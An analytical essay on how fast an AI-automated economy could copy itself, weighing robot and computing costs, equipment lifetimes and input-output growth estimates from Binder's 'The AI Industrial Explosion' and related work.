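AI systems are unusually well suited to research on AI software because the work uses code and data, the experiments require no physical labor, and a computer can often score the results. TasteVal's scoring, for example, typically takes less than ten minutes. Researchers testing a new crop variety have to wait a season to weigh the harvest, and those running a drug trial have to wait for patients to recover or fall ill.

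Success in software is therefore weak evidence about λ or φ in agriculture, medicine or mining. The estimates by Bloom and colleagues already differ by a factor of 20 or more between chips and crops, and human researchers did the work in both fields. AI could narrow the gap by predicting the outcomes of experiments that people now have to carry out, but it could also widen it if thinking becomes abundant in every field while physical tests stay slow.

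An automated economy could relieve part of this shortage by building more laboratories, greenhouses and test rigs. A million field trials could then run side by side. But if a plant breeder needs results from ten successive annual harvests, the work still takes ten years.

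## What a machine worker costs, how long it lasts and what it produces

An economy can copy existing machine workers without waiting for research. How fast it can copy them depends on how much capital each machine worker requires, what share of that capital is lost each year, and how much work the machine does. In the growth formula sA − δ, δ is the share lost each year, and the other two numbers help determine A. Doubling a machine worker's price or halving its speed doubles the investment needed to add the same amount of labor.

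### Payback time and annual cost

The payback time is how long a machine takes to earn back its price:

payback time = price / (value of a year's work − yearly running costs).

It ignores what happens afterward, so a machine that breaks down the day after paying for itself looks as good as one that lasts ten years. Annual cost takes account of this:

annual cost = price × (interest rate + depreciation rate) + yearly running costs.

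Owners bear the interest cost even if they don't borrow, because they could have invested the money elsewhere.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes a $30,000 robot body that works at human speed for all 8,760 hours of the year. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours, so one body replaces about four people, at a cost of $7,500 per worker replaced. At $30 an hour, a year of its work is worth about $260,000, so the body pays for itself in six weeks. A robot that worked only one person's hours would take six months to pay for itself.

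The AI that controls the body runs in a data center. Binder prices an installation with eight Nvidia chips at $425,000, including its share of the building, power supply and cooling. It performs about 30 quadrillion operations a second, and he assumes that matching a human brain takes one quadrillion. Since people work less than a quarter of the time, the installation replaces about 130 of them, at roughly $3,300 each. Binder says it pays for itself in about a week, but by his figures it would take two and a half weeks if a worker costs $70,000 a year. The error doesn't affect the growth model, which uses the underlying figures.

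A machine worker that does physical work needs both a body and computing, which together take about $10,800 of capital. By Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, growth would pass 30 percent a year if each worker took less than $15,000 of capital, even with only 20 percent of output reinvested.

Interest makes up a much larger share of the cost when growth is fast. In an economy that reinvests everything, the return on capital equals the growth rate. At a continuous growth rate of 80 percent, roughly Binder's central estimate for plants that run around the clock, a dollar invested in factories becomes $2.20 within a year, so nobody would invest it in a robot that returned 5 percent. The table assumes that all the equipment lasts five years, so it depreciates by 20 percent a year, and leaves out running costs.

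| Interest rate | Robot body, per worker replaced | Computing, per worker replaced | Total per year | Total if equipment costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $1,900 | $800 | $2,700 | $27,000 |
| 30 percent | $3,800 | $1,600 | $5,400 | $54,000 |
| 80 percent | $7,500 | $3,300 | $10,800 | $108,000 |

At Binder's prices, machine labor is far cheaper than a $70,000 employee, even in the bottom row. At ten times those prices, it would still be much cheaper than the employee at today's interest rates, but more expensive at an interest rate of 80 percent. An economy with such expensive machine workers would therefore have to grow more slowly.

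Advocates often leave interest out of their cost estimates. The think tank RethinkX calculates that a $10,000 robot working 22 hours a day for five years would supply labor for about 25 cents an hour. With interest at 80 percent, the same robot would cost about $1.25 an hour. These figures also rest on assumed prices and working hours.

Robots that pay for themselves in six weeks could take longer than that to double in number, because a robot's price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. The manufacturer spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If robots are to double every year, new factories have to pay for themselves about ten times as fast, and building them within weeks would raise costs further. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) starts with a payback time of five months, for a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year.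 It lengthens that estimate to between one and two years to allow for the factory costs, then shortens it to about a year or less because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

### What robots cost in 2026

Some humanoid robots already cost less than $30,000. Humanoid.guide's *China humanoid prices plunge as Unitree cites 72% drop* reports that Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, told investors its average humanoid price fell from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000) in 2025. Unitree's entry-level R1 sold for about $4,100 in mid-2026. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Unitree earns a 67 percent gross margin on its G1 model at a price of $27,300, which would put the production cost near $9,000.

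But these are mostly small machines, and the G1 is about the size of a child. SemiAnalysis adds that Unitree's humanoids have a reputation for imperfect reliability and that few buyers consider them useful outside entertainment and research. Robots meant for factory work cost far more. 廖 (2026) reports in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* that UBTECH, another Chinese company, sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 for about 820 million yuan, including services. That comes to roughly $105,000 each. Edwards (2026) reports in *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop* that one leading developer put the cost at several hundred thousand dollars. Edwards co-founded a company that sells competing automation, but the UBTECH figure also suggests that $30,000 for a capable full-size machine is a forecast rather than a current price.

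Binder argues that a humanoid uses much the same parts as a car and would cost tens of thousands of dollars if it were made in the volumes of the car industry. Current volumes are tiny by comparison, and nobody knows them exactly. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists two estimates of world shipments, 19,100 and just over 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's claim that China alone shipped more than 30,000. Another Chinese industry body put the country's total above 40,000.

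Factories buy conventional industrial robots in large numbers, so their average price is a useful check on Binder's figure. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted 542,076 installations in 2024 in *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025), and *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values the market at $16.7 billion. The average is about $31,000 a robot, which is close. Most of these robots are arms bolted to the floor, though, and buyers also pay for grippers, safety equipment and programming. Better AI should remove much of the programming cost.

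### What robots can do in a working day

The strongest result for humanoids comes from parcel sorting. In a 10-hour contest held by the American company Figure, a robot sorted 12,732 packages and an intern sorted 12,924, according to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robot nearly matches intern in sorting test*. Edwards reports that specialized sorting machines handle between 1,300 and nearly 3,000 packages an hour, so a humanoid is not the best choice even for a task it does nearly as well as a person. Binder makes the same point but argues that it supports his position, because cheaper specialized machines would lower the cost of replacing workers.

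Robots do less well at other tasks. BMW, which has tested Figure's robots at a plant in South Carolina, acknowledged in August 2026 that they were still slower than people, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). The head of Aitu, a Chinese maker of sewing robots, put its machine at 20 to 30 percent of human efficiency in 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), a report on humanoids in factories. A robot that worked around the clock would replace four people if it matched human speed, but only one at a quarter of that speed.

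Humanoids do not yet work around the clock either. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* reports that Figure's robots processed more than 38,000 packages in about 30 hours in a public demonstration. But several robots handed the work off to one another, according to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*. They processed about 1,270 packages an hour, the same as the single robot in the contest, so the group seems to have done one robot's work. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* identifies the battery as the main obstacle to longer hours. Swappable packs or fast charging could solve this, and a robot that stays at one workstation could plug into the wall.

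The next table shows how price, hours and speed combine. A robot that runs all year at human speed counts as four workers, and a year of one person's work is valued at $70,000. The last two rows are meant to resemble the more expensive factory humanoids of 2026.

| Price of robot | Share of the year at work | Speed compared with a person | Workers replaced | Capital per worker | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
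| $30,000 | All | 100 percent | 4 | $7,500 | 6 weeks |
| $30,000 | All | 25 percent | 1 | $30,000 | 5 months |
| $100,000 | All | 100 percent | 4 | $25,000 | 4 months |
| $100,000 | Two-thirds | 50 percent | 1.3 | $75,000 | 13 months |
| $100,000 | Two-thirds | 25 percent | 0.7 | $150,000 | 26 months |

Today's robots may therefore need 10 or 20 times as much capital per worker as Binder assumes, for the tasks they can do. Aitu itself estimates a payback time of about 18 months, measured against Chinese wages, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026).

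Reliability is harder to put into such a table. Aitu says its robot separates pieces of fabric correctly 97 percent of the time, for one product and one type of fabric. At that rate, it would fail about once in 33 attempts, interrupting a sewing line many times a day. But PIABOT Robotics reports its G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error at an electronics manufacturer. On another production line, a G2 tapped holes in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for a worker. Both G2 results come from the company, and each concerns a single repetitive task.

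Performance drops in unfamiliar surroundings. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure's robots completed 56 percent of trials of household tasks, such as making beds and folding towels, in 30 homes new to them. A model trained without Figure's data on human behavior completed only 9 percent, so the improvement is encouraging. Still, a household that had to redo 44 percent of the chores would save much less than 56 percent of the labor.

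Companies have also overstated what their robots were doing. Fortune (2025) found that until March 2025, a Figure robot at the BMW plant had operated only during off-hours, for practice, although Figure's chief executive had given the impression of a much larger operation. But by the summer of 2026, BMW had judged a pilot successful and planned to deploy a newer model.

The cause of each failure determines how much this evidence weakens Binder's estimate. He assumes AI that can do everything people do, and argues that machines have long lacked adequate control. Human operators have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and have also used them to perform surgery. Better AI should therefore help existing robots work faster and succeed more often. It could increase battery capacity or make finger joints last longer only by helping engineers design better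 ones.

### How long robots last

Nobody has run large numbers of humanoids in factories long enough to measure how long they last. He Xiaopeng, chairman of the Chinese carmaker XPeng, said in November 2025 that robots tightening screws in factory tests wore out quickly, and that one robot hand cost as much as employing a worker for several years, according to GMT8 Press' *He Xiaopeng responds to the commercial landing scene of humanoid robots* (2025). If the hands fail first, their price and lifetime may matter more than those of the rest of the body.

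Industrial arms last much longer. IFR (2026) reports that the number of robots in use grew by 9 percent in 2025 to 5 million, while factories installed more than 600,000. These figures imply that about 190,000 robots left service, or 4 percent of the earlier stock. However, the federation estimates retirements from an assumed service life and doesn't measure wear directly.

Continuous work wears out a machine faster. If a robot's joints last for 20,000 hours, it lasts ten years working one shift and a little over two years working nonstop. Binder's assumption of 8,760 hours a year makes each robot more productive but might raise its depreciation from 10 percent a year to 44 percent. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the annual cost per robot would more than triple, but the robot would do more than four times as much work, so each hour of work would still cost less.

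### What the computing costs

Binder's figure for the brain comes from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 study for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One of Carlsmith's methods multiplies the number of signals that cross the brain's synapses each second by the number of operations a computer might need to imitate the effect of each signal. He puts the first number between 10 trillion and 1,000 trillion and the second between 1 and 100, which gives a range of 10 trillion to 100,000 trillion operations a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 1,000 trillion would be enough.

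| Operations per second to match a brain | Workers replaced per installation | Computing capital per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 13,000 | $33 |
| 1 quadrillion | 130 | $3,300 |
| 100 quadrillion | 1.3 | $330,000 |

At the top of the range, computing alone would cost about $80,000 a year per worker at a 5 percent interest rate and a five-year life, which is more than the employee costs. The calculation also assumes that chips run at their maximum speed. Nvidia's advertised peak for this generation of chips relies on a shortcut that skips some multiplications, and without that shortcut the peak is about half as high. If software used 40 percent of the lower peak, an installation would replace about 26 people instead of 130, at a cost of $16,000 per person.

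The estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain, which nobody knows how to write for every job. Binder regards one quadrillion as a loose upper limit on what is physically necessary. That may be true in principle, but the first AI able to do a given job could be much less efficient than the brain.

For jobs that AI can already do, the prices of working AI agents are better evidence of what machine labor costs. In TasteVal, the test of AI research described in the previous section, the best model cost about 3 percent as much per attempt as a human expert. Binder's assumptions imply a similarly low ratio. At his rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, computing would cost about $1,100 a year per worker replaced, or 1.5 percent of the cost of a $70,000 employee. Binder also finds AI far cheaper than people for transcription, routine translation and short computer programs. These comparisons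 leave out the jobs that AI cannot yet do, some of which may need much more computing.

A high initial price would probably not last. Forethought estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that the efficiency of AI software doubles at least once a year. Together, these trends cut the cost of a fixed capability by a factor of at least 2.8 a year. At that rate, computing that started at ten times Binder's price would fall to his price in a little over two years, and computing that started at a hundred times his price would do so in about four and a half. Robot technology improves more slowly, with efficiency doubling perhaps every one to four years.

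A robot also needs an onboard computer, which Binder leaves out of the price of the body. SemiAnalysis explains that some control has to happen within a fixed time, because if the robot reacts too late, the object it was reaching for may have moved. A distant data center can plan the work, but fast corrections to balance and grip need hardware nearby.

### Wear, obsolescence and the life of AI chips

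Large cloud companies generally spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts. In late 2025, the investor Michael Burry argued that this was too long for AI chips, since Nvidia's product cycle was only two to three years. The companies' defenders answer that older chips can still do less demanding work. The assumed lifespan greatly affects current profits. With interest at 5 percent, a chip costs 38 percent of its price each year if it lasts three years and 22 percent if it lasts six.

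With interest at 80 percent, the two figures are 113 and 97 percent, so the shorter life adds only about a sixth to the cost. The effect is similar if every chip works perfectly until it fails. An economy growing at a continuous rate of 80 percent makes 11 times as many chips as it did three years earlier, so if chips last three years, replacing them takes 9 percent of production. If they last six years, it takes less than 1 percent. In an economy growing by 3 percent a year, replacements would take more than 80 percent of production in either case. Durability is worth much less when growth is fast, so cheaper factories that wear out sooner could be worthwhile.

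The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of loss. A worn-out chip no longer works, whereas an obsolete one still does as many calculations but is worth less because a newer chip does them more cheaply. Statisticians estimate depreciation largely from the age at which firms retire their equipment, and firms retire it for both reasons. Binder uses these official rates in his growth estimates, but he also assumes that technology stands still, in which case nothing would become obsolete. If official depreciation were 10 percent a year and half of it were obsolescence, the correct rate for his calculation would be 5 percent. An economy that reinvested everything would then grow 5 percentage points faster than he estimates.

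If technology improves, owners lose money as their old machines become obsolete. But they scrap working equipment only because the replacement does more for the money, so a growth estimate that includes this loss must also include the gains from better machines.

Heavier use would wear equipment out faster than the official depreciation rates imply, because those rates reflect equipment that mostly stands idle at night. Binder calculates that if wear rose in proportion to output, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower with plants running around the clock except for maintenance, and 9 points lower if they never stopped. Both reductions are small compared with his estimated growth rates of 79 and 126 percent.

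### Which errors would matter

Binder's data include about $34 trillion of American equipment, buildings and public infrastructure, or some $200,000 per worker. A $10,800 machine worker adds only 5 percent to that $200,000, so doubling its price would hardly slow growth. At ten times the price, it would add about half. Binder calculates that this would cut the growth rate by around 40 percent, so that at today's operating hours the economy would double every 2.1 years instead of every 1.2. He later wrote that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly, which understates the slowdown he calculated. But growth would still be very fast by any historical standard, and the robots of 2026 are not hopelessly far from that tenfold case.

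Underestimating the cost of computing a hundredfold, which Carlsmith's range allows, would be more serious. The computing for each worker would then cost more than all the other capital the worker uses, and prices might have to fall for several years before the economy could grow quickly by copying itself.

Errors about reliability have a different effect because unreliable robots need human supervisors. Edwards expects that one person will be able to supervise 50 or more robots, and that some supervision will always be needed. Supervisors' wages would add only about $1,400 a year for each worker replaced, but the number of available supervisors would limit how much work robots could do. If everyone supervised 50 robots, the robots could do about 50 times as much work as today's labor force. An economy that doubled every year would reach that limit in less than six years.

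## Input-output estimates of how fast an automated economy could copy itself

Robots and chips are only a small part of what a self-copying economy would have to build. It would also need steel mills, power plants, machine tools and the factories that make machine tools, all in the right proportions. The growth formula sA − δ treats all of this as a single stock of capital. Input-output tables treat each industry separately, so economists can use them to calculate how fast the industries could reproduce one another.

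### Leontief's tables and von Neumann's growth rate

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s to study how industries depend on each other. Each industry has a column that lists its inputs, like a recipe. The column for aluminum smelting, for example, shows how many dollars of electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of aluminum. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns. According to Binder, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could remobilize for a war with the Soviet Union.

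The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy could expand if all its output went back into production. The fastest steady rate is called the von Neumann growth rate.

An economy with two industries is small enough to solve by hand. One industry makes machines, including robots, and the other makes materials. There are no human workers, and the quantities are invented.

| Needed for one unit of yearly output | Machine industry | Materials industry |
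|---|---|---|
| Materials used up during the year | 0.5 | 0 |
| Machines installed | 1 | 1 |
| Materials built into structures | 0 | 1 |

A tenth of the machines and structures wears out each year. To grow at a rate g, the economy must therefore produce new capital equal to g + 0.1 of its existing stock. Call this sum h. If the economy makes m units of machines and n units of materials a year, it has m + n machines installed and n units of structures. All new machines go into the stock, while materials go either into machines or into structures:

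m = h(m + n)

n = 0.5m + hn.

The second equation gives n = 0.5m/(1 − h). Substituting this into the first gives h² − 2.5h + 1 = 0, whose solutions are 0.5 and 2. If h were 2, the economy would have to produce a negative quantity of materials, so h must be 0.5. The economy grows by 40 percent a year and makes equal amounts of machines and materials.

The next table compares this mix with two others over one year, assuming that new capital starts work at the end of the year.

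| Machines made | Materials made | Change in installed machines | Change in structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | +57 percent | −10 percent |
| 100 | 100 | +40 percent | +40 percent |
| 50 | 100 | +23 percent | +65 percent |

In the middle row, 20 of the 100 new machines replace worn-out ones and the other 80 are added to a stock of 200. Half of the materials go into making machines, 10 units go into repairing structures, and 40 go into building new ones. In the top row, making machines uses up all the materials, so structures decay and the new machines soon have nowhere to work.

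No other mix can grow faster than 40 percent a year for long. If a unit of machines costs the same as a unit of materials, each industry earns 40 percent a year on its capital after wear. The total value of capital therefore grows by 40 percent in every row, but only the mix in the middle row can sustain that rate.

With hundreds of industries the calculation has the same form. Let x be the list of industry outputs, U the table of inputs used up, W the table of yearly replacements and C the table of installed capital, each per unit of output. Then

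x = Ux + Wx + gCx.

This is an eigenvalue problem. Its solution is a mix of industries that keeps its proportions as it grows, together with its growth rate. If all the industries depend on each other, the Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees that only one growth rate is compatible with positive output in every industry.

### The data behind Binder's estimate

In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder solves this problem for 398 American industries. The recipes come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) tables for 2017, the most recent this detailed. The BEA's fixed-asset accounts give the value of each industry's equipment and structures, divided into about 60 asset types. They also give depreciation rates, which are typically 10 to 20 percent a year for equipment and 2 to 4 percent for structures.

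Private companies also use roads, water systems and publicly owned power plants, which the accounts for private capital omit. Binder adds $7.1 trillion for this infrastructure and divides it among the industries that use it. For example, an industry that buys more transportation gets a larger share of the highways.

The fixed-asset accounts cover only about 70 industries, while the recipes cover 398, so each of the 398 is assigned the same capital per dollar of output as the broader industry it belongs to.

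Binder first treats labor as free and then adds two new industries, one making robots and the other selling computing. Every industry buys computing in proportion to its total wages, and robots in proportion to its wages for physical work. Since nobody yet makes robots on the necessary scale, Binder assumes that the robot industry's mix of inputs is an average of those for machinery, electronics, motor vehicles and electrical equipment. Robot factories are assumed to need the same capital as car factories.

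### Growth rates at four levels of plant use

Because most factories don't run all night, Binder calculates growth at four levels of use. "Current" is how plants actually operate. "Full production" means running at capacity within existing shifts. "Emergency" means staffing every plant around the clock, as in a war, with realistic stops for maintenance. The last level assumes every plant runs all 168 hours of the week, which is physically impossible but gives an upper limit.

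Each row below adds one cost to those included in the row above. Rates are continuously compounded, so 0.61 means a rise of 84 percent from one year to the next.

| Costs included | Current | Full production | Emergency | 168 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Twice as much capital for mining and fuel extraction | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
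| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time with all these costs | 1.5 years | 1.3 years | 1.2 years | 9 months |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns. Robots could change tools and repair machines faster than people, but furnaces would still have to cool. All the figures assume that people consume nothing, and allowing for consumption would lower them considerably.

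Running plants for longer hours raises growth because the same equipment produces more. In the two-industry example, doubling the output of every plant would halve the capital needed per unit of output. If the yearly wear stayed the same, growth would rise from 40 to 90 percent. Construction, which makes up a fifth of output in the fastest-growing mix, has a lot of room for such gains because its crews work about 40 hours a week.

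### Why the rate is higher than total capital suggests

A simple AK calculation gives growth of 34 percent a year, much lower than the 61 percent in Binder's calculation with free labor and current operating hours. The second part of Binder's series, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics*, puts American fixed assets at roughly $50 trillion. GDP in 2017 was about $19.5 trillion, so A, the ratio of output to capital, would be 0.39. The growth rate is A minus 5 percent depreciation, assuming all output is reinvested.

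Most of the difference comes from capital that the growing economy doesn't need to copy. Much of the $50 trillion consists of houses, shops, offices and hospitals. Suppose the two-industry economy also had 450 units of housing that provided 100 units of services a year. Total output, after subtracting the materials used up, would be 250 units a year, or one-third of the 750 units of capital. After subtracting wear, the AK formula would give growth of 23 percent. But the machine and materials industries could still grow by 40 percent, because neither needs houses.

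The fastest-growing mix of American industries therefore looks very different from today's economy.

| Industry | Share of output now | Share in the fastest-growing mix |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7 percent | 19.5 percent |
| Machinery | 1.1 percent | 17.1 percent |
| Primary metals | 0.6 percent | 6.7 percent |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0 percent | 6.4 percent |
| Electronics | 1.1 percent | 6.4 percent |
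| Motor vehicles | 1.8 percent | 6.2 percent |
| Robots | almost none | 1.4 percent |
| Data centers | not listed separately | 0.5 percent |

Robots and data centers together make up less than 2 percent, so paying for machine workers lowers growth only from 0.61 to 0.56. The 0.61 figure excludes any effect from longer operating hours, which account for the higher figures in the columns to its right.

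### Ores, oil and electricity

An economy that doubles every 1.2 years is ten times as large after about four years, so it would soon have to use poorer deposits. If each ton of rock contains half as much metal, miners must dig and crush twice as much rock to get the same amount of metal. Binder assumes that the capital needed per ton of metal rises in proportion, but only for mining and milling, because smelting starts from the same concentrate whatever the quality of the ore.

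Copper is the main concern among the metals used in bulk. Ore averaged about 2 percent copper in 1900 and averages 0.5 percent today. In an economy ten times as large, miners would mine ore with about 0.15 percent copper, and each ton of metal would need 3.3 times as much mining capital. Below about 0.1 percent, copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminum could replace copper in most wiring. Motors that use aluminum instead of copper are about 1.3 times as large, which most factories could tolerate.

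Metals make little difference to the growth rate. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines all needed five times as much capital, growth at emergency hours would fall only from 0.79 to 0.78. Oil and gas matter far more, since the same increase in their capital needs would lower it to 0.58. Binder estimates that building the world's existing capital took about a third of all the oil ever extracted. Doubling that capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel burned during construction, and about 1,500 billion remain. Cheap oil would run short after one or two doublings. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times as large. Coal would last much longer, but burning so much would be catastrophic for the climate.

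The growth table understates this problem. It allows for extraction by doubling capital needs, which is meant to cover both poorer ores and a switch to renewable power. This gives growth of 0.70 at emergency hours. But when Binder models the switch directly, growth is 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, both at the costs expected for 2030. At 2023 costs, growth with solar and storage falls to 0.37, a doubling time of 1.9 years. Even that is optimistic, because four hours of storage won't keep factories running through the night. Solar power without batteries gives 0.68, but that's hard to reconcile with plants that operate around the clock.

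None of these rates account for construction delays. Binder acknowledges that an automated economy without fossil fuels would probably take closer to two years than one to double.

### Waiting for factories

A half-built factory ties up steel and machinery without producing anything. This matters little at ordinary growth rates, but an economy growing at 0.8 a year would more than double during a two-year construction project.

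*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster* illustrates the effect with a single industry. If capital produces new capital at a rate a, and each new piece takes T years to come into use, growth satisfies

g = a × e^(−gT).

When *a* is 0.8, growth is 0.8 with no delay, 0.59 with a six-month delay, 0.49 with a one-year delay and 0.38 with a two-year delay. Delays also reduce the growth gained from other improvements. With a one-year delay, doubling *a* from 0.8 to 1.6 raises growth only from 0.49 to 0.75.

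In the full calculation, Binder sets the delay at one month for equipment and six months for structures. The average delay is about half the construction time, because builders install the last materials just before a factory opens. A six-month delay therefore means a project of about a year. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

Growth would still be fast if building took much longer than this. If structures had an average delay of two years, which implies four years of construction, and equipment had a delay of six months, growth at emergency hours would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 a year. The economy would then double every 18 months.

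### The same calculation for other countries

Binder repeated the free-labor calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using 2018 tables with 45 industries. He rejects the rates for the United Kingdom (0.92) and Ireland (1.14) because the British capital data appear faulty and multinational companies report profits in Ireland that they earned with factories elsewhere. The rates for the other 16 countries range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, which implies a doubling time of 1.3 years.

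The American rate in this comparison is also 0.54, lower than the 0.61 from the detailed tables. Broad industries combine activities that need a lot of capital with others that need little, so the calculation can't favor those that need little. More detailed tables might therefore raise the figures for the other countries too.

The comparison is good evidence that the American result does not depend on something peculiar to American industry. It is much weaker evidence that the method is sound, since any flaw in the method would affect the results for all 18 countries. It also leaves out China, the largest manufacturer, because Binder couldn't find reliable data.

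### Estimates from other methods

Several other authors have found doubling times near one year, and Binder cites this agreement to support the result. But they measured different things, and not all of them worked independently.

Hanson's doubling time of 18 months is the most independent figure, as it dates from 2001 and uses no industry data, but its closeness to Binder's result is partly a coincidence. Hanson's estimate depends on falling computer prices, while Binder's holds technology constant. Hanson's is also sensitive to its parameters. When he raised the weights of labor, computers and other capital by 20 percent and adjusted technological progress to keep present-day growth the same, the doubling time fell below six months.

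Forethought's estimate of about a year is closer in method to Binder's. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar derived it from the payback time of a robot. Like Binder, they assume that AI can do all mental work while physical technology stays roughly as it is. Davidson also commented on Binder's drafts.

The research organization Epoch AI studied the supply of parts for humanoid robots in 2025. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics* reports that Epoch found production of established kinds of robot had doubled every 10 to 16 months, and that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. This is evidence that robot factories can expand quickly, but they drew on a much larger economy for steel, power and workers, so their record doesn't show how fast that whole economy could copy itself.

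The researcher Carl Shulman estimated in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that doubling the research workforce is enough for four or five doublings of computing power, so each doubling takes less time than the last until some other input runs short. This acceleration depends on technological progress, so it neither supports nor contradicts an estimate for an economy that only copies itself.

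An engineer who commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster* analyzed a machine shop instead of national accounts, and estimated that a shop with human staff that made its own equipment would take about a year to double its capital. The engineer calls this analysis much cruder than Binder's, but it uses different data.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) remarks that just a few people produced the influential analyses of explosive growth. Agreement among these analyses makes a simple arithmetic error less likely, but it does little to test the assumption nearly all of them share, that machines can do every job in production.

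### Chip-making as a hidden bottleneck

Some of Binder's readers expect chips to hold back growth even though data centers account for so little output. Chip factories have long lead times, and the most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints very fine patterns using machines that few people know how to build.

Binder replies that the chip industry is small enough for extra spending to make up for the delay in bringing new factories into use. Suppose a chip factory takes two years to come into use and the economy grows at a rate of 0.59 a year. The economy will need 3.3 times as many factories in two years, so builders must have 2.3 under construction for each one now operating. This is affordable if chip factories are a small part of the economy, but it would be a huge burden if they were most of it. Makers could also turn to older kinds of chip, whose production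 is easier to expand, but each machine worker would then need more chips and electricity.

This is a good answer for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. It is less convincing for the first few years, because nobody will have started building the necessary factories two years earlier. Binder also concedes that a broad industry category could hide a bottleneck and that he had not investigated chips in detail.

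Such an oversight is quite possible because the capital data cover only about 70 industries, so the calculation gives a chip factory the same capital per dollar of output as the average electronics plant. Going from 71 industries to 398 raised the free-labor rate from 0.57 to 0.61, but this doesn't rule out hidden bottlenecks. The finer version splits up only what industries buy from one another and still uses the coarse figures for how much capital they need.

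Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing would slow growth by only about 40 percent. A shortage that money could not fix for several years would be worse, because it would cap the number of machine workers.

### Dollars and physical quantities

The input-output tables are in dollars, but copying an economy means producing physical goods such as steel and machines. Prices would also change enormously if machines did all the work, which seems to undermine a calculation based on 2017 prices.

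Price levels don't affect the growth rate. Suppose that a unit of machines in the two-industry example costs $3 and a unit of materials costs $1. The materials that go into a dollar's worth of machines fall from 50 cents to about 17 cents, but each dollar's worth of materials requires three times as many dollars of installed machines. These changes cancel out, and growth is still 40 percent. An appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster* states the general rule that changing the prices leaves the von Neumann rate the same.

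The rule holds exactly only if each industry sells one uniform product at one price. But a dollar spent on electronics may buy a cheap sensor or part of an advanced processor. The fastest-growing economy would buy a different mix of products from today's, so the average recipe might not suit it. Using 398 industries instead of 45 reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

The way statisticians value old equipment could cause a larger error. The BEA's figures give the current value of the capital stock after depreciation. A stamping press halfway through its life may be worth half as much as a new one but still stamp as many panels, and an economy that copied itself would have to build new presses at full cost. If all capital worked perfectly for 15 years while losing value evenly, the accounts would show only about half the capital needed for a new set of factories. Growth with free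 labor and current hours would then be a little under 0.4 instead of 0.61, even after allowing for fewer replacements. Real equipment becomes less productive with age, so the correction is probably smaller, but it could easily matter more than the price of robots.

### Fixed production methods

The calculation assumes that industries keep using their 2017 methods. Companies chose those methods when labor was expensive and borrowing was cheap, so they bought durable machines that saved on workers. In an automated economy, less durable machines that need more labor would often be more profitable. Binder estimates in the third part of the series that adapting known methods in this way would raise the rate to between 1 and 2 a year, so the estimate in the first part is cautious in this respect.

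In another respect it is optimistic, because it assumes that twice as many factories can always make twice as much. A steel mill also needs a site, cooling water and access to a port or railway, and companies built the existing mills where these were easy to get. Land doesn't appear in the tables, since no industry produces it. Binder adjusts for poorer mines but not for poorer sites. Land earns only a small share of income, so leaving it out should matter little over the first few doublings, but it should matter much more for an economy hundreds of times its present size.

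### A possible rate and a likely one

A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but shows very little about how likely it is. History supports this criticism. By Binder's own calculations, the American economy's von Neumann rate with free labor was more than twice as high in 1947 as in 2017. Actual growth has been far below the von Neumann rate since 1947 because factories could not make their own workers.

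The calculation rules out the idea that machines, mines and power plants inherently take decades to reproduce themselves, which would be one reason to expect slow growth after full automation. But a high von Neumann rate does not make full automation more likely, and it is not evidence of whether the owners of the machines would choose to expand at close to the maximum speed.

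## How much of its output an automated economy would reinvest

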